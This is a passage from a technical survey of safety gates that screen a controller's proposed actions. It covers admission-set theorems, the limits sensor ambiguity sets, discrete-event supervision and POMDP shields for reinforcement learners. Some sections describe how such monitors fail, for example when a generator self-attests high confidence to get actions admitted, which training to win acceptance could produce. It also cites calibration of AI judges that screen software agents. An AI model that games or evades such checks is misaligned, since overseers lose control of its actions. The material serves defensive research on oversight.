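Wan and colleagues therefore certify the whole admission set instead of a single action. In their setting, a machine runs for a fixed number of decisions. Before each decision, the gate computes an admission set from its own record: the sensor readings so far, the actions the machine has executed, the times the fallback took over, and the gate's earlier admission sets. The generator then proposes an action.

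The generator may use the machine's true state, all the noise so far and the admission set, and it may plan across many steps. No real controller has all these advantages, so a guarantee that holds against this generator also holds against a planner that retries, a new software version or a saboteur.

What the generator can't do is get round the gate. The *no-bypass rule* makes this precise:

- If the proposal is in the admission set, the machine executes it. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.
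- The generator has no other route to the actuators.
- The gate computes the admission set without using anything the generator tells it, beyond what is already in the gate's own record.

A gate has *setwise soundness* at level alpha if the admission set contains no nonviable action, except with probability at most alpha.

### The worst generator at one decision

The first half of the theorem concerns a single decision. The highest probability of executing a nonviable proposal, over all generators, equals the probability that the admission set contains a nonviable action.

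No generator can do worse than this. If the machine executes a nonviable proposal, the no-bypass rule implies that the proposal was in the admission set, so the set contained a nonviable action. The probability of executing a nonviable proposal is therefore at most the probability that the set contains a nonviable action.

One generator that performs this badly compares the admission set with the true state. If the set contains a nonviable action, the generator proposes that action and the gate admits it. Otherwise, the generator proposes a fixed default action, which is either in the set and therefore viable, or outside the set and replaced by the fallback. A nonviable action is therefore executed exactly when the set contains one, so the two probabilities are equal.

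(If there are infinitely many actions, Wan and colleagues also have to assume that the generator can pick the bad action in a way that gives well-defined probabilities. With a finite or countable list this is automatic.)

So a gate is guaranteed to keep nonviable proposals below a given level, whatever the generator, if and only if it is setwise sound at that level. In the mixed example above, the guaranteed level for the ten-proposal gate is 37%. The 26% figure holds only for a generator that picks blindly, and the 5% figure is not a guarantee about the set.

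A per-action test can still work if the gate limits the number of proposals it considers. Since alpha is at most k times p, a gate that considers up to 50 proposals per decision can keep alpha within 5% by requiring an error rate of at most 0.1% for each, however the errors are related. This much stricter test will usually refuse more viable actions, and the approach doesn't help when the generator can choose from a continuous range.

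The alternative is to derive the whole set from one estimate of the state, as in the car example, where all proposals were checked against one friction reading. The chance that an estimation error makes the set wrong then does not grow with the number of actions the generator tries. Filters that alter an action as little as possible already have this property when the state measurement is exact and the model is correct, because the commands that satisfy their constraints form an admission set.

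### From one decision to a whole run

Even if no nonviable proposal gets through, a run is safe only if the fallback works when it takes over. The *design-time certificate* provides this assurance. It covers every run in which, at each step, either the machine executes a viable proposal, or the fallback takes over and all the earlier admission sets were sound. The certificate guarantees that such runs meet the safety requirement throughout, except with a stated residual risk that must hold for every generator.

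The bound for the whole run now takes only a few steps. Suppose the certificate holds and every admission set is sound. Every proposal the machine executes is then viable, and whenever the fallback takes over, it does so after an unbroken series of sound sets. The certificate covers exactly this kind of run, so there is no violation. A violation therefore requires either that the certificate fails or that at least one admission set is unsound. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

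probability of a violation ≤ sum of alpha over all decisions + residual risk of the certificate

With 100 decisions, an alpha of 0.01% at each and a residual risk of 0.1%, the chance of a violation is at most 1.1%. The errors don't have to be independent. But each alpha has to hold after any history the generator could bring about, because the generator could steer the machine to the places where the gate is weakest.

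The right-hand side of the bound doesn't depend on the generator, so engineers can retrain the generator or replace it in the middle of a run without changing the bound. A bad generator makes the machine less useful, because more of the generator's proposals fall outside the admission set and the fallback takes over more often.

Wan and colleagues distinguish between the two halves of the theorem. Sound admission sets are necessary and sufficient for keeping out nonviable proposals under every generator. Together with the certificate, they are also sufficient for actual safety, but they are not necessary for it. In the corridor example, a gate that admits the controller that always turns round is always safe, even though its admission set is unsound because the fallback would crash there.

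### What breaks without each assumption

Suppose the generator can send commands directly to the motors on a random 1% of decisions. The machine then executes nonviable actions at least 1% as often as the generator chooses them, and nothing limits how often it chooses them. Wan and colleagues call this a lower bound on safety violations, but by their own distinction it is a lower bound on nonviable actions, which don't always lead to a violation.

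Ensuring that no action can bypass the gate is only part of the requirement. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which deals with software agents, lists similar conditions for a mandatory gate, including two that are easy to overlook. The system must handle decisions and their effects one after another, so that the gate judges each action against what has actually happened. The system must also block the action if the gate fails.

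**Skipping the check when the generator is confident.** A gate that skips the check whenever the generator reports high confidence may save time, but it loses its guarantee, even if the generator has been right in the past. A generator that always reports full confidence would get every action admitted, so no alpha below one would hold. Training that rewards a controller for getting its actions accepted could produce this behavior even if the controller isn't hostile.

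The gate may still use the generator's suggestions to shrink the set, as long as nothing the generator reports can add an uncertified action. For example, the gate can compute a sound set and then keep only the actions that the generator suggested. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the general fault "self-attestation", where a check may be strict but the value it checks comes from the party being examined. This can be hard to spot because, in their setting, an agent that adds a configuration file can change which tests run without touching the tests.

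**The guarantee requires a fallback certified from the states the car reaches.** Suppose the car is 18 m from the obstacle, travelling at 10 m/s on a wet road. The gate correctly refuses both coasting and accelerating, so the admission set is empty. With no nonviable action in the set, alpha is zero at every decision. The fallback brakes at once but needs 20 m to stop, so the car hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s. Correct admission decisions could not prevent the collision because the car started outside the region where its fallback works.

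The certificate also doesn't cover a run after a single wrong admission, such as letting the car coast from 24 m on the wet road. The bound still holds because its calculation already includes the unsound set as if it were a violation.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof is short because the certificate supplies most of what it needs. The certificate has to establish that the fallback works from every state the gate may hand over, that viable actions lead back to such states, and that the model of the machine is accurate enough for both. Wan and colleagues leave open how to compute the viability map or obtain the certificate, and they report no experiment. The requirement that the residual risk hold for every generator is especially demanding, and Lin and Bansal's tests on randomly drawn states would not meet it.

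The theorem also assumes that alpha is small, but a gate that can't distinguish safe states from dangerous ones may have to refuse useful actions to keep it small.

**Long runs.** The sum grows with every decision. The car decides twice a second, or 7,200 times an hour. With an alpha of 0.1% at each decision, the sum over an hour is 7.2, which is uninformative as a bound because no probability exceeds one. The actual probability can also be high. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsound admission set in an hour would be over 99.9%. To keep the sum for the hour below 1%, alpha would have to be below about 1.4 in a million.

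Demonstrating such a rate by testing takes a lot of data. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers AI judges that screen the actions of software agents, and splits the permitted risk equally among the steps in the same way. In one experiment, Ray calibrated 23 judges to miss at most 5% of attacks at a single step, and all 23 ended up with thresholds that blocked everything, including harmless requests. Conformal calibration can't certify a miss rate below 1/(N + 1) from N examples, so a 5% rate requires at least 19 attacks. The data set had 35, but calibration used half of them, so only 17 or 18 were available. Spreading the same 5% over 100 steps raises the requirement to 1,999 attacks without a miss. Even with a looser target of 10% at a single step, one judge refused 78% of harmless requests.

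Ray also describes calibrating on whole episodes, which avoids dividing the risk by the number of steps. An episode counts as a failure if anything in it goes wrong. This gives a better figure for long runs, but the guarantee is no longer independent of the generator, because past episodes came from a particular generator and must be representative of future ones. Even adding a gate can change the episodes. On 389 tasks with planted attacks, a lenient gate stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 other attacks succeeded only with the gate in place. Ray takes this as evidence that refusals change what the agent proposes next.

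Wan and colleagues keep that independence by replacing the sum with a single probability that the gate's state estimate covers the true state throughout the run. If the gate then derives its admission sets by a fixed calculation that is always correct, this step adds no further risk. But the estimate must stay valid whatever actions the generator chooses.

The theorem assumes a single gate between the generator and the machine. With several gates, the guarantee can fail. Suppose a car has separate gates for the throttle and the steering, and each gate checks its own command with the other held fixed. The steering gate admits a sharp turn, which is safe at the current speed, and the throttle gate admits hard acceleration, which is safe on a straight path. Together, the two commands tip the car over.

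Sharing observations doesn't fully solve this. Wan and colleagues trace the difficulty to a result that Barrett and Lafortune published in 2000. A single supervisor can use its observations and the commands it has allowed to work out which states are possible. With several supervisors, the states that one can rule out may depend on what another would have done in situations the first never sees. The requirement that each alpha hold after any history would then need an analysis that the theorem doesn't supply.

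Multiplying the separate failure rates can't replace that analysis, because the failures can be correlated. Zhao and colleagues had two agents work one after the other in the same workspace, and both agents broke the policy in the same run four times as often as independent failures would predict. For the car, the simplest fix is to have a single gate check steering and throttle commands as pairs. The theorem then applies again, but the gate has a larger set of actions to certify.

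## The limit set by states that look alike

Any gate can bring alpha to zero by refusing every action, but keeping alpha small while still admitting useful actions is harder. How well a gate can do both depends on how well it can tell safe states from dangerous ones. A second theorem by Wan and colleagues quantifies this dependence.

### Three quantities that add up to at least one

Suppose an action is viable in one state but not in another, as coasting at 24 m is viable on a dry road but not on a wet one. The gate can't observe the road surface, only readings that are more likely on one surface than on the other. The *total-variation distance* between the two states, delta, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same observable event. If the gate's only reading comes from a friction sensor that reads "dry" on 70% of dry roads and 40% of wet ones, delta is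 0.3. Delta ranges from 0, when the two roads look identical to the gate, to 1, when the gate can tell them apart with certainty.

By the theorem, every gate satisfies

alpha + beta + delta ≥ 1

Here alpha is the gate's risk on the wet road, and beta is the chance that it blocks coasting on the dry road. The proof has three steps.

1. Coasting is nonviable on the wet road, so the admission set is unsound whenever it contains coasting. The gate therefore admits coasting on the wet road with probability at most alpha.
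2. The gate's decision depends only on what it observes, and perhaps on random numbers that it draws in the same way on both roads. So the probability that it admits coasting is at most delta higher on the dry road than on the wet one, which makes it at most alpha + delta.
3. By the definition of beta, the gate admits coasting on the dry road with probability 1 − beta. So 1 − beta ≤ alpha + delta, which rearranges to the theorem.

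The proof doesn't depend on how the gate makes its decision, so the limit still applies with a larger neural network or a faster computer. A better generator doesn't help either, because the gate can't rely on the generator's description of the road.

With alpha at 0.01 and delta at 0.3, beta is at least 0.69. A gate that wrongly admits coasting on at most 1% of wet occasions must therefore refuse it on at least 69% of dry ones. The table gives this minimum for other values, and its last column gives the exact figure for a sensor with Gaussian noise.

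| Distance (delta) | Minimum refusals, alpha = 0.10 | Minimum refusals, alpha = 0.01 | Gaussian sensor, alpha = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 9% | 17% |

The last column is higher because delta doesn't determine how useful a sensor is when alpha has to be small. A useful sensor then needs a reading that almost never occurs on a wet road. Suppose a sensor reads "dry" on 31% of dry roads and only 1% of wet ones. Its delta is 0.3, and a gate that admits coasting on a "dry" reading has an alpha of 0.01 and a beta of 0.69, which is the minimum. The friction sensor above also has a delta of 0.3, but it reads "dry" on 40% of wet roads. To keep alpha at 0.01, the gate could act on only one in forty of those readings, so it would admit coasting on less than 2% of dry occasions.

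For Gaussian noise, Wan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, give the exact condition. If changing the road surface shifts the reading by m standard deviations of the noise, a gate can achieve given values of alpha and beta only if

m ≥ z(alpha) + z(beta)

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability p. To hold both errors to 5%, m must be at least 3.29, which corresponds to a delta of 0.90. The simple theorem requires the same delta, because for Gaussian noise the two conditions agree whenever alpha and beta are equal. They part when one error has to be much rarer than the other, which is the usual situation in safety work.

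Long runs require a much lower alpha. To keep the summed risk over an hour of driving below 1%, the car's gate needed an alpha of about 1.4 in a million at each decision. With a sensor whose m is 3.29 and one new reading per decision, the gate would refuse coasting on about 92% of dry occasions, although the simple theorem requires only 10%. A gate can refuse much less often by pooling its readings, since a road surface rarely changes from one half second to the next.

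*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) examines the same conflict between reliability and usefulness in AI systems that modify themselves. The gate classifies each proposed modification as safe or unsafe from a few measured features. In one calculation, it judges a million proposals with a total risk budget of one false acceptance. If safe and unsafe modifications differ by one standard deviation, the best possible classifier would accept only about 87 out of a million safe ones. A gate that accepts what it can prove safe would accept about 500,000. But such proofs require the gate to inspect the modification itself, and a gate that has only sensor readings cannot prove that a road is dry if a wet road could produce the same readings.

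Alpha in the theorem refers to the wet road alone, so it does not depend on how common wet roads are. If one road in a thousand is wet, a gate that always admits coasting at 24 m is right 99.9% of the time, but its alpha on the wet road is still one. The theorem also applies only when the two states require different decisions. Being unable to observe the obstacle's colour does not make the gate's decisions worse, because the same actions are viable whatever the colour.

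### What more measurements can buy

A gate can sometimes raise delta by acting to learn more about the system, which engineers call *active probing*. For example, the car could brake hard briefly while still far from the obstacle to see how quickly it slows. Wan and colleagues therefore define delta as the distance that the best probing strategy could achieve with a given number of measurements, including strategies that choose each measurement based on earlier ones. If the best strategy leaves delta at 0.3, the table's minimum refusals apply to every strategy.

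For one common model they also bound how fast delta can grow. Each reading is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise, and the noise is independent from one reading to the next. Let s be the largest shift, in standard deviations of the noise, that changing from one state to the other can cause in a single reading, whichever probe the gate chooses. The derivation uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, which adds up over successive readings. Each reading contributes at most s²/2, so n readings contribute at most ns²/2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits delta to the square root of half the divergence, which gives

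delta ≤ s√n / 2

So to double this limit, the gate needs four times as many measurements.

Suppose the gate monitors tyre noise through a microphone, and a wet surface shifts each reading by a tenth of a standard deviation. One reading gives a delta of at most 0.05, and 36 readings give at most 0.3. For an alpha of 0.01 and a beta of 0.05, delta must be at least 0.94, which takes at least 354 readings. The exact Gaussian condition requires 1,578. Collecting those at 100 readings a second takes nearly 16 seconds, during which the car travels 158 m, so the microphone can help only if monitoring starts long before the car nears the obstacle.

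At 400 readings the limit on delta reaches one and no longer constrains anything. A different inequality still does. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, sharpened a result of Bretagnolle and Huber from the 1970s, and in this model their version implies

alpha + beta ≥ 0.69 · exp(−ns²/2)

After 400 readings, alpha and beta must still add up to at least 0.09. This lower bound shrinks quickly as n grows but never reaches zero.

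All this assumes that some probe responds to the difference between the two states. If none does, s is zero and delta stays at zero however many measurements the gate takes. For example, a truck's load may sit low or high. A sharp turn is viable with a low load but tips the truck over with a high one. A scale under the truck measures only the total weight, which is the same in both cases, so repeated weighing can't show how high the load sits. A gentle turn, during which the gate measures how far the truck leans, would distinguish the two states.

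The choice of probe also matters for the car. In the simple model of the earlier sections, a wet road limits braking to 2.5 m/s². Braking more gently than that slows the car equally on wet and dry roads, so only braking harder can distinguish them. But braking that hard slows the car unnecessarily if the road is dry.

Averaging also fails when the readings share an error. For example, dry gravel might sound just like wet asphalt. If the gate has to allow for gravel, they are two states with a delta of zero, and listening longer won't separate them.

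Sensors limit controllers without a gate in a similar way. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) derived an upper bound on how well any controller can perform with a given sensor. The bound depends on how well the robot could do without the sensor and on how much information the sensor provides. In one of their examples, a robot had to choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles. They computed from samples, with 95% confidence, that no controller could avoid a collision more than 79% of the time with a sensor that measured distance in five directions. A neural network with a sensor that measured 50 directions succeeded about 86% of the time, a rate that no amount of training could achieve with the five-direction sensor.

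*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) gives a later bound that corrects a weakness of this approach over many steps. The earlier method estimated the sensor's information from the states that the system would pass through without feedback. A good controller keeps the system in a much smaller region, where the sensor provides less information, so the earlier method overestimated what sensing could achieve. On a simple problem whose lowest possible cost is known, the new lower bound reached over 80% of that cost at moderate sensor noise. Both bounds concern average performance, which may be good even if the controller always fails in some rare state. The theorem about gates avoids this problem because it compares two particular states.

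### Living with the ambiguity

A partly observed machine can still run safely. Always braking, for example, satisfies the theorem for any value of delta. The theorem rules out a gate that can judge an action both reliably and usefully at the moment of decision when its readings don't distinguish the two states. Wan and colleagues list three alternatives for a gate that must guarantee worst-case safety.

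The designer can exclude the dangerous state in advance. If the car runs only inside a dry warehouse, the gate no longer has to allow for a wet road and can admit coasting at 24 m, even though the sensors are no better than before. A pipe may still burst, so the design-time certificate should include that possibility in its residual risk. If the designer underestimates it, no sensor reading at run time will correct the mistake.

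A related measure changes the machine so that the two states no longer require different decisions. If the car's speed limit were 9.7 m/s, coasting for half a second and then braking would take 23.7 m on a wet road. Coasting at 24 m would then be viable on both surfaces, and the gate wouldn't need to distinguish between them.

The second alternative is to use only actions that are viable in every state the gate can't rule out. This can work surprisingly well. Majumdar and colleagues analyse a standard puzzle in which a robot moves along a row of five squares. The third square is the goal, where the robot stays once it arrives, and the fifth is lava. The robot starts on one of the first four squares and doesn't know which. Moving right takes it toward the goal from the first two squares but into the lava from the fourth. Moving left is safe on all four, since a robot at the left end stays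 where it is.

After one move left, the robot is either on the first square or at the goal. Moving right is now safe in both cases, and two moves right bring it to the goal, so the robot never needs to find out where it started. This fixed sequence averages 3.425 points out of 5. The upper bound for any controller with a useless sensor is 3.5, so no such controller could do much better. The first move makes up for the useless sensor by bringing different starting positions together. Many tasks have no such move, and in those tasks the common admissible set may be empty.

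In that case the gate switches to the fallback, as it does with the car at 24 m. The fallback is in effect a commonly viable course of action that engineers certified in advance.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) illustrates the difficulty of doing without a certified fallback. Its analysis includes "stuck" states, which are not yet unsafe but in which the gate can't certify any action. The analysis can't put a lower bound on the safety of an action taken from a stuck state or, in general, limit how often the agent reaches one. The proof of overall safety therefore assumes that the agent never does. A certified fallback makes this assumption unnecessary, provided that the fallback works in every state where the gate might get stuck.

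A fourth possibility, outside worst-case admission, is for the operator to accept some risk and admit an action that is nonviable in a state the gate can't rule out. Suppose that, according to records, 1% of the roads the car uses are wet. If the gate always admits coasting at 24 m, it is wrong on 1% of roads and never refuses coasting on a dry one. An operator might accept this, particularly because the resulting collision would happen at only about 2.2 m/s. But the 1% is an average over roads. The gate is wrong on every wet road, and the average becomes wrong if the car moves to a rainier region.

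Other methods accept a bounded risk that the state estimate is off by more than a set margin, and apply a strict rule to every state within that margin. The filter in *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) enlarges the obstacles by a margin that covers the estimation error throughout a run with a stated probability, such as 95%. It admits only commands that keep the estimated state clear of the enlarged obstacles, so the true state stays safe for the whole run with at least that probability. The operator can choose a higher probability, but the wider margin this requires rules out more commands. A wide margin may even leave no room to pass between two obstacles that are in fact far enough apart.

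### The older condition for perfect safety

In the 1980s, control theorists studying *discrete-event systems* were familiar with the case in which two states look exactly alike. They describe these systems, such as factories, railways and communication networks, as sequences of separate events. A supervisor can see only some events and can prevent only some events. The designer specifies which sequences are permitted, and the theorists asked whether a supervisor could allow all of those and no others.

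Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, and Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues (1988), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations*, worked out when this is possible. Two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- *Controllability*: no event that the supervisor can't prevent ever leads from a permitted sequence to a forbidden one.
- *Observability*: if two permitted sequences look the same to the supervisor, and the same event can follow either of them, then the specification allows that event after both or after neither.

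If observability fails, the supervisor would have to both allow and forbid the same event on the same evidence. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) still uses the theorem in this form.

A computer can check observability directly. In *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*, Schmidt teaches a method that follows pairs of sequences that produce the same observations and searches for an event that is allowed after one sequence but forbidden after the other. The computation grows with the number of states in the system times the square of the number of states in the specification, which is manageable for small systems.

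When the check fails, the designer has to permit a smaller set of sequences. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, give an example with two vehicles on a one-way track of four sections between two stations. The vehicles must never be on the same section at once. Stoplights can hold them at some of the junctions, but the detectors miss one of the crossings. The computed supervisor makes the second vehicle wait at the station until the first has reached the fourth section, although with perfect information the second could often have set off earlier. This supervisor allows 32 of the 40 transitions between states in the collision-free behaviour.

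There may also be no single best supervisor. Ramadge and Wonham point out that two supervisors can each permit something the other forbids, even though no supervisor can permit both. They avoid this problem with a stricter condition called normality, under which the supervisor's observations always determine whether the sequence so far is permitted. There is always a largest set of sequences that meets this condition, but it may exclude some that a less strict supervisor could allow.

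Wan and colleagues present their theorem as the statistical form of the observability condition and do not claim to be the first with the basic idea. If delta is zero and the gate may never make a mistake, beta must be one, so the gate always refuses the disputed action. The older theory reaches the same conclusion. It also deals with whole sequences of decisions and shows when a suitable supervisor exists, whereas their theorem only sets a minimum on the errors for one decision.

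The quantitative version also covers states that a sensor can only partly tell apart. For example, the sensor reads "dry" on 31% of dry roads and 1% of wet ones. Under a theory based only on what is possible, the gate must always forbid coasting, because a wet road can also produce a "dry" reading. If the designer allows an alpha of 0.01, the gate can let the car coast 31% of the times the road is dry.

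## Shields for agents in grid worlds with hidden state

Much of the research on gates based only on what is possible, not on how likely it is, uses agents that move around a grid. The number of situations is then finite, so a computer can work out the admission sets exactly. Researchers call the gate a shield. The generator is usually an agent that learns by trial and error, so it needs protection most at the start, when it picks actions more or less at random.

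### Tracking what is possible

The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has finite sets of states, actions and observations. It gives the probability of every next state for each state and action, and the probability of every observation for each state. The agent receives the observations but never the state.

The *belief support* is the set of states that have positive probability given the actions and observations so far. For the car at 24 m it contains two states, one with a dry road and one with a wet road. The gate updates it after every step. If the support was B, the agent took action a and the new observation is z, the new support is

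B′ = { s′ : a can lead from some state in B to s′, and s′ can produce z }

In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) require the agent to reach a goal state with probability one and never enter a forbidden state. A belief support is *winning* if some policy based only on the observation history meets both requirements from every state in the support. A *winning region* is a set of winning supports, and a shield needs one that the agent can stay inside while completing the task. The shield then allows an action if every belief support that could result lies in that region.

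### Two exits and a window

Suppose a robot has to leave this small grid:

| Left exit | Landing | Right exit |
|---|---|---|
| **Lookout** | **Start** | **Wall** |

An obstacle blocks one of the two exits, and the robot doesn't know which. It always knows its own position. From the start it can go up to the landing or left to the lookout, where a window shows whether the left exit is blocked. The only way out of the lookout is back to the start. On the landing the robot can wait, go left or go right, but it can't get back down.

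Until the robot enters an exit, there are eight possible belief supports. One can find the winning ones by working backwards from the exits:

1. On the landing, a robot that knows where the obstacle is can take the other exit. If the obstacle could be on either side, both exits might cause a collision and waiting achieves nothing, so this support is not winning.
2. At the start, a robot that knows where the obstacle is can go up and then take the free exit. At the lookout it has this knowledge and can return to the start. All these supports are winning.
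3. At the start, a robot that doesn't know must not go up, because that leads to the losing support. If it goes left, the window reduces the support to a single state. Both possible results are winning, so this support is winning too.

| Robot's position | Where the obstacle may be | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Either side | Left |
| Start | One known side | Left, up |
| Lookout | One known side | Right |
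| Landing | Left | Right, wait |
| Landing | Right | Left, wait |
| Landing | Either side | None (the shield prevents this case) |

Going up without looking would leave the robot stuck on the landing, because the fallback is the winning policy, which has only the robot's own observations. A cruder test over single states would still admit the move, because it assumes a fallback that can see the obstacle. Such a fallback could go up and then right if the obstacle is on the left, or up and then left if it is on the right, so going up seems viable in both states and would be in the common admissible set. Computing the region over belief supports instead of single states avoids this mistake.

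The shield doesn't force the robot to move, so the robot could wait on the landing forever. Junges and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the goal with probability one if it is *fair*, meaning that it keeps trying every allowed action in any situation that keeps recurring. Choosing at random among the allowed actions is enough, but the proof puts no limit on how long the robot takes to reach the goal.

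### Finding large winning regions

A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports. One of the test grids that Junges and colleagues used has only 65 states but about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports, far too many to examine one by one.

Every subset of a winning support is also winning, because ruling out a state never makes an action more dangerous. The program therefore stores only the largest winning supports it finds. It can't simply merge them, because the union of two winning supports may not be winning, as with "obstacle on the left" and "obstacle on the right" on the landing.

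To find winning supports, the program uses a satisfiability solver, which searches for true-or-false values that meet a long list of logical conditions. Some variables state whether the policy takes a certain action after a certain observation, and others state whether the policy can reach a certain state. The conditions are roughly these:

- The policy has at least one action for every observation.
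- If it can reach a state, it can also reach every state that its actions there might lead to.
- It can't reach a forbidden state.
- From every state it can reach, some possible path leads to a goal.

Any solution to this encoding is a winning policy that is memoryless, meaning it looks only at the current observation. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) introduced the encoding and showed that finding such a policy is NP-complete. The problem is therefore hard in the worst case, but solvers often work well on problems of this kind.

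Many tasks need some memory, however. Junges and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which three corridors lead down from the left end, middle and right end of a five-cell top row. The goal is at the bottom of the middle corridor, and the bottoms of the other two are forbidden. The robot sees only which neighbouring cells are open, so the upper parts of the corridors look alike. A robot that starts in an outer corridor must go up it and later go down the middle one, which no memoryless policy can do.

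Their solution is to add shortcuts. The solver first finds a policy that takes a robot at either end of the top row to the middle and then down. The program adds "follow this policy" as a new action, so a robot in an outer corridor can now go up and then use it. The program repeats this until the solver finds nothing new. Stopping early still gives a valid winning region, but a smaller one, so the shield refuses more actions. Even a complete run can miss supports that need more memory.

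The method finished all twelve test problems on a laptop, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. A standard model checker that worked on the full set of belief supports finished three. The method took 30 seconds on the 65-state grid and about 12 minutes on the largest problem, which had 13,021 states.

### Why the probabilities don't matter

The solver's conditions depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. The probability of entering a forbidden state is zero only if no possible sequence of events leads there. Inside the winning region, the agent always has some chance of reaching the goal within a limited number of steps, and if it fails, it is still in the region and can try again. With unlimited attempts it succeeds with probability one, whether each attempt has a 90% chance or a 0.1% chance. The designer therefore only has to list the possible transitions,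 which is much easier than measuring their probabilities.

The problem is still hard in general. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) completed the proof that it is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time on some instances. A winning policy may also need memory that grows exponentially with the number of states. If the agent could see the state, polynomial time would be enough.

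Finding the highest achievable probability of success is harder than deciding whether that probability can be one. No algorithm can compute or even approximate the highest probability for every POMDP over runs of unlimited length. According to *Revealing POMDPs* (2025), the exact problem remains undecidable even when the policy is limited to finite memory.

Requiring zero risk rules out some good policies. Suppose the window occasionally shows the wrong picture, whichever exit is blocked. Both pictures are then possible in both states, so looking never shrinks the belief support, and no action at the start is winning. But if the errors are independent, the robot could look a hundred times, trust the majority and leave with a tiny risk of collision. *Revelations* (2024) proves that when the only requirement is to avoid forbidden states, if policies can make the risk arbitrarily small, some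 policy has zero risk. The robot can't achieve zero risk here because it also has to reach an exit. If it only had to avoid collisions, it could stay at the start.

Allowing a small risk can force a shield to interfere with agents that are already safe, even when they can see the state. A zero-risk shield need never do this, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can guarantee a risk limit above zero and always avoid it. Suppose the limit is 1% and a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each of which offers a gamble with a 2% risk. A robot that would gamble in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 1%, so a shield that never interferes with safe robots must allow the gamble in both rooms, since either could be the one the robot chooses. But then a robot that always gambles has a risk of 2%.

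### Learning behind a shield

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined these shields with five standard methods of reinforcement learning. They used six simulated tasks:

- *Obstacle*: cross a maze of traps with an uncertain starting point and step length.
- *Refuel*: cross a grid on limited fuel, with noisy readings of position and fuel.
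- *Evade*: reach an exit without being caught by a faster robot that is often out of sight.
- *Avoid*: keep away from patrols that move at uncertain speed.
- *Intercept*: catch another robot before it leaves the grid.
- *Rocks*: collect a valuable rock but no dangerous one, where only a close inspection can tell them apart.

The table gives the number of safety violations for REINFORCE, one of the five methods, averaged over the tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and each episode could contain at most one violation.

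| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, about 63% of training episodes ended in a violation. The theory predicts the zeros, because the simulations followed the same model the program used to compute the shield. The zeros therefore show that the software works, but not what happens when the model is wrong. The last row is more surprising, because the agent largely learned to avoid the forbidden actions by itself when the shield faded out gradually. That may be good enough where a violation is costly but not dangerous.

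The shield usually improved rewards as well. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. A shielded one couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it found the reward early and could learn from it. In the same task, a shielded agent with only the raw observations did far better than an unshielded one, even when the unshielded agent also received the belief support and the list of actions the shield would have allowed.

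The shield did not always help. In Evade, the actions it blocked rarely led to a collision, so blocking them hardly changed the average reward. In Refuel, the shield sent the rover back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of fuel. When episodes were very short, an unshielded rover could do better, because it took the risk and often reached the goal in fewer than 13 steps.

### Building a shield from smaller ones

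Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, tried to handle larger problems by dividing the states into parts and computing a shield for each. In Obstacle and Refuel, the parts are the four quadrants of the grid. Evade and Intercept have 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. If a part doesn't contain the goal, its shield has as its target a neighbouring part that leads to the goal. While the agent runs, each shield receives the belief-support states in its part, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

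| Task | States | Time for one shield | Time for composed shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

The paper reports a gain of two orders of magnitude in the size of problem it can handle, but the state counts it lists show a gain of about five times. The largest problem that the single shield solved had 10,368 states, and the largest listed for the composed shields had 49,235. The gain may be greater for the largest Evade grid, for which the paper gives no total. The problems were also divided into parts by hand.

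Agents with composed shields had no violations. During learning, they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with none. After learning, agents with either kind of shield succeeded in 95% of runs.

The paper's safety theorem covers only the avoidance of forbidden states, and the grid with two exits shows why reaching the goal is harder to guarantee. Suppose one small shield covers the states with the obstacle on the left and another covers those with it on the right. At the start, both allow the robot to go up. On the landing, one allows only going right or waiting and the other only going left or waiting, so the robot can only wait, which avoids a collision but keeps it from ever reaching an exit. A single shield would have sent it to the lookout first. The same could happen in Evade and Intercept, where the division into small shields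 depends partly on the position of a robot that the agent often can't see.

### Errors in the model and too many possibilities

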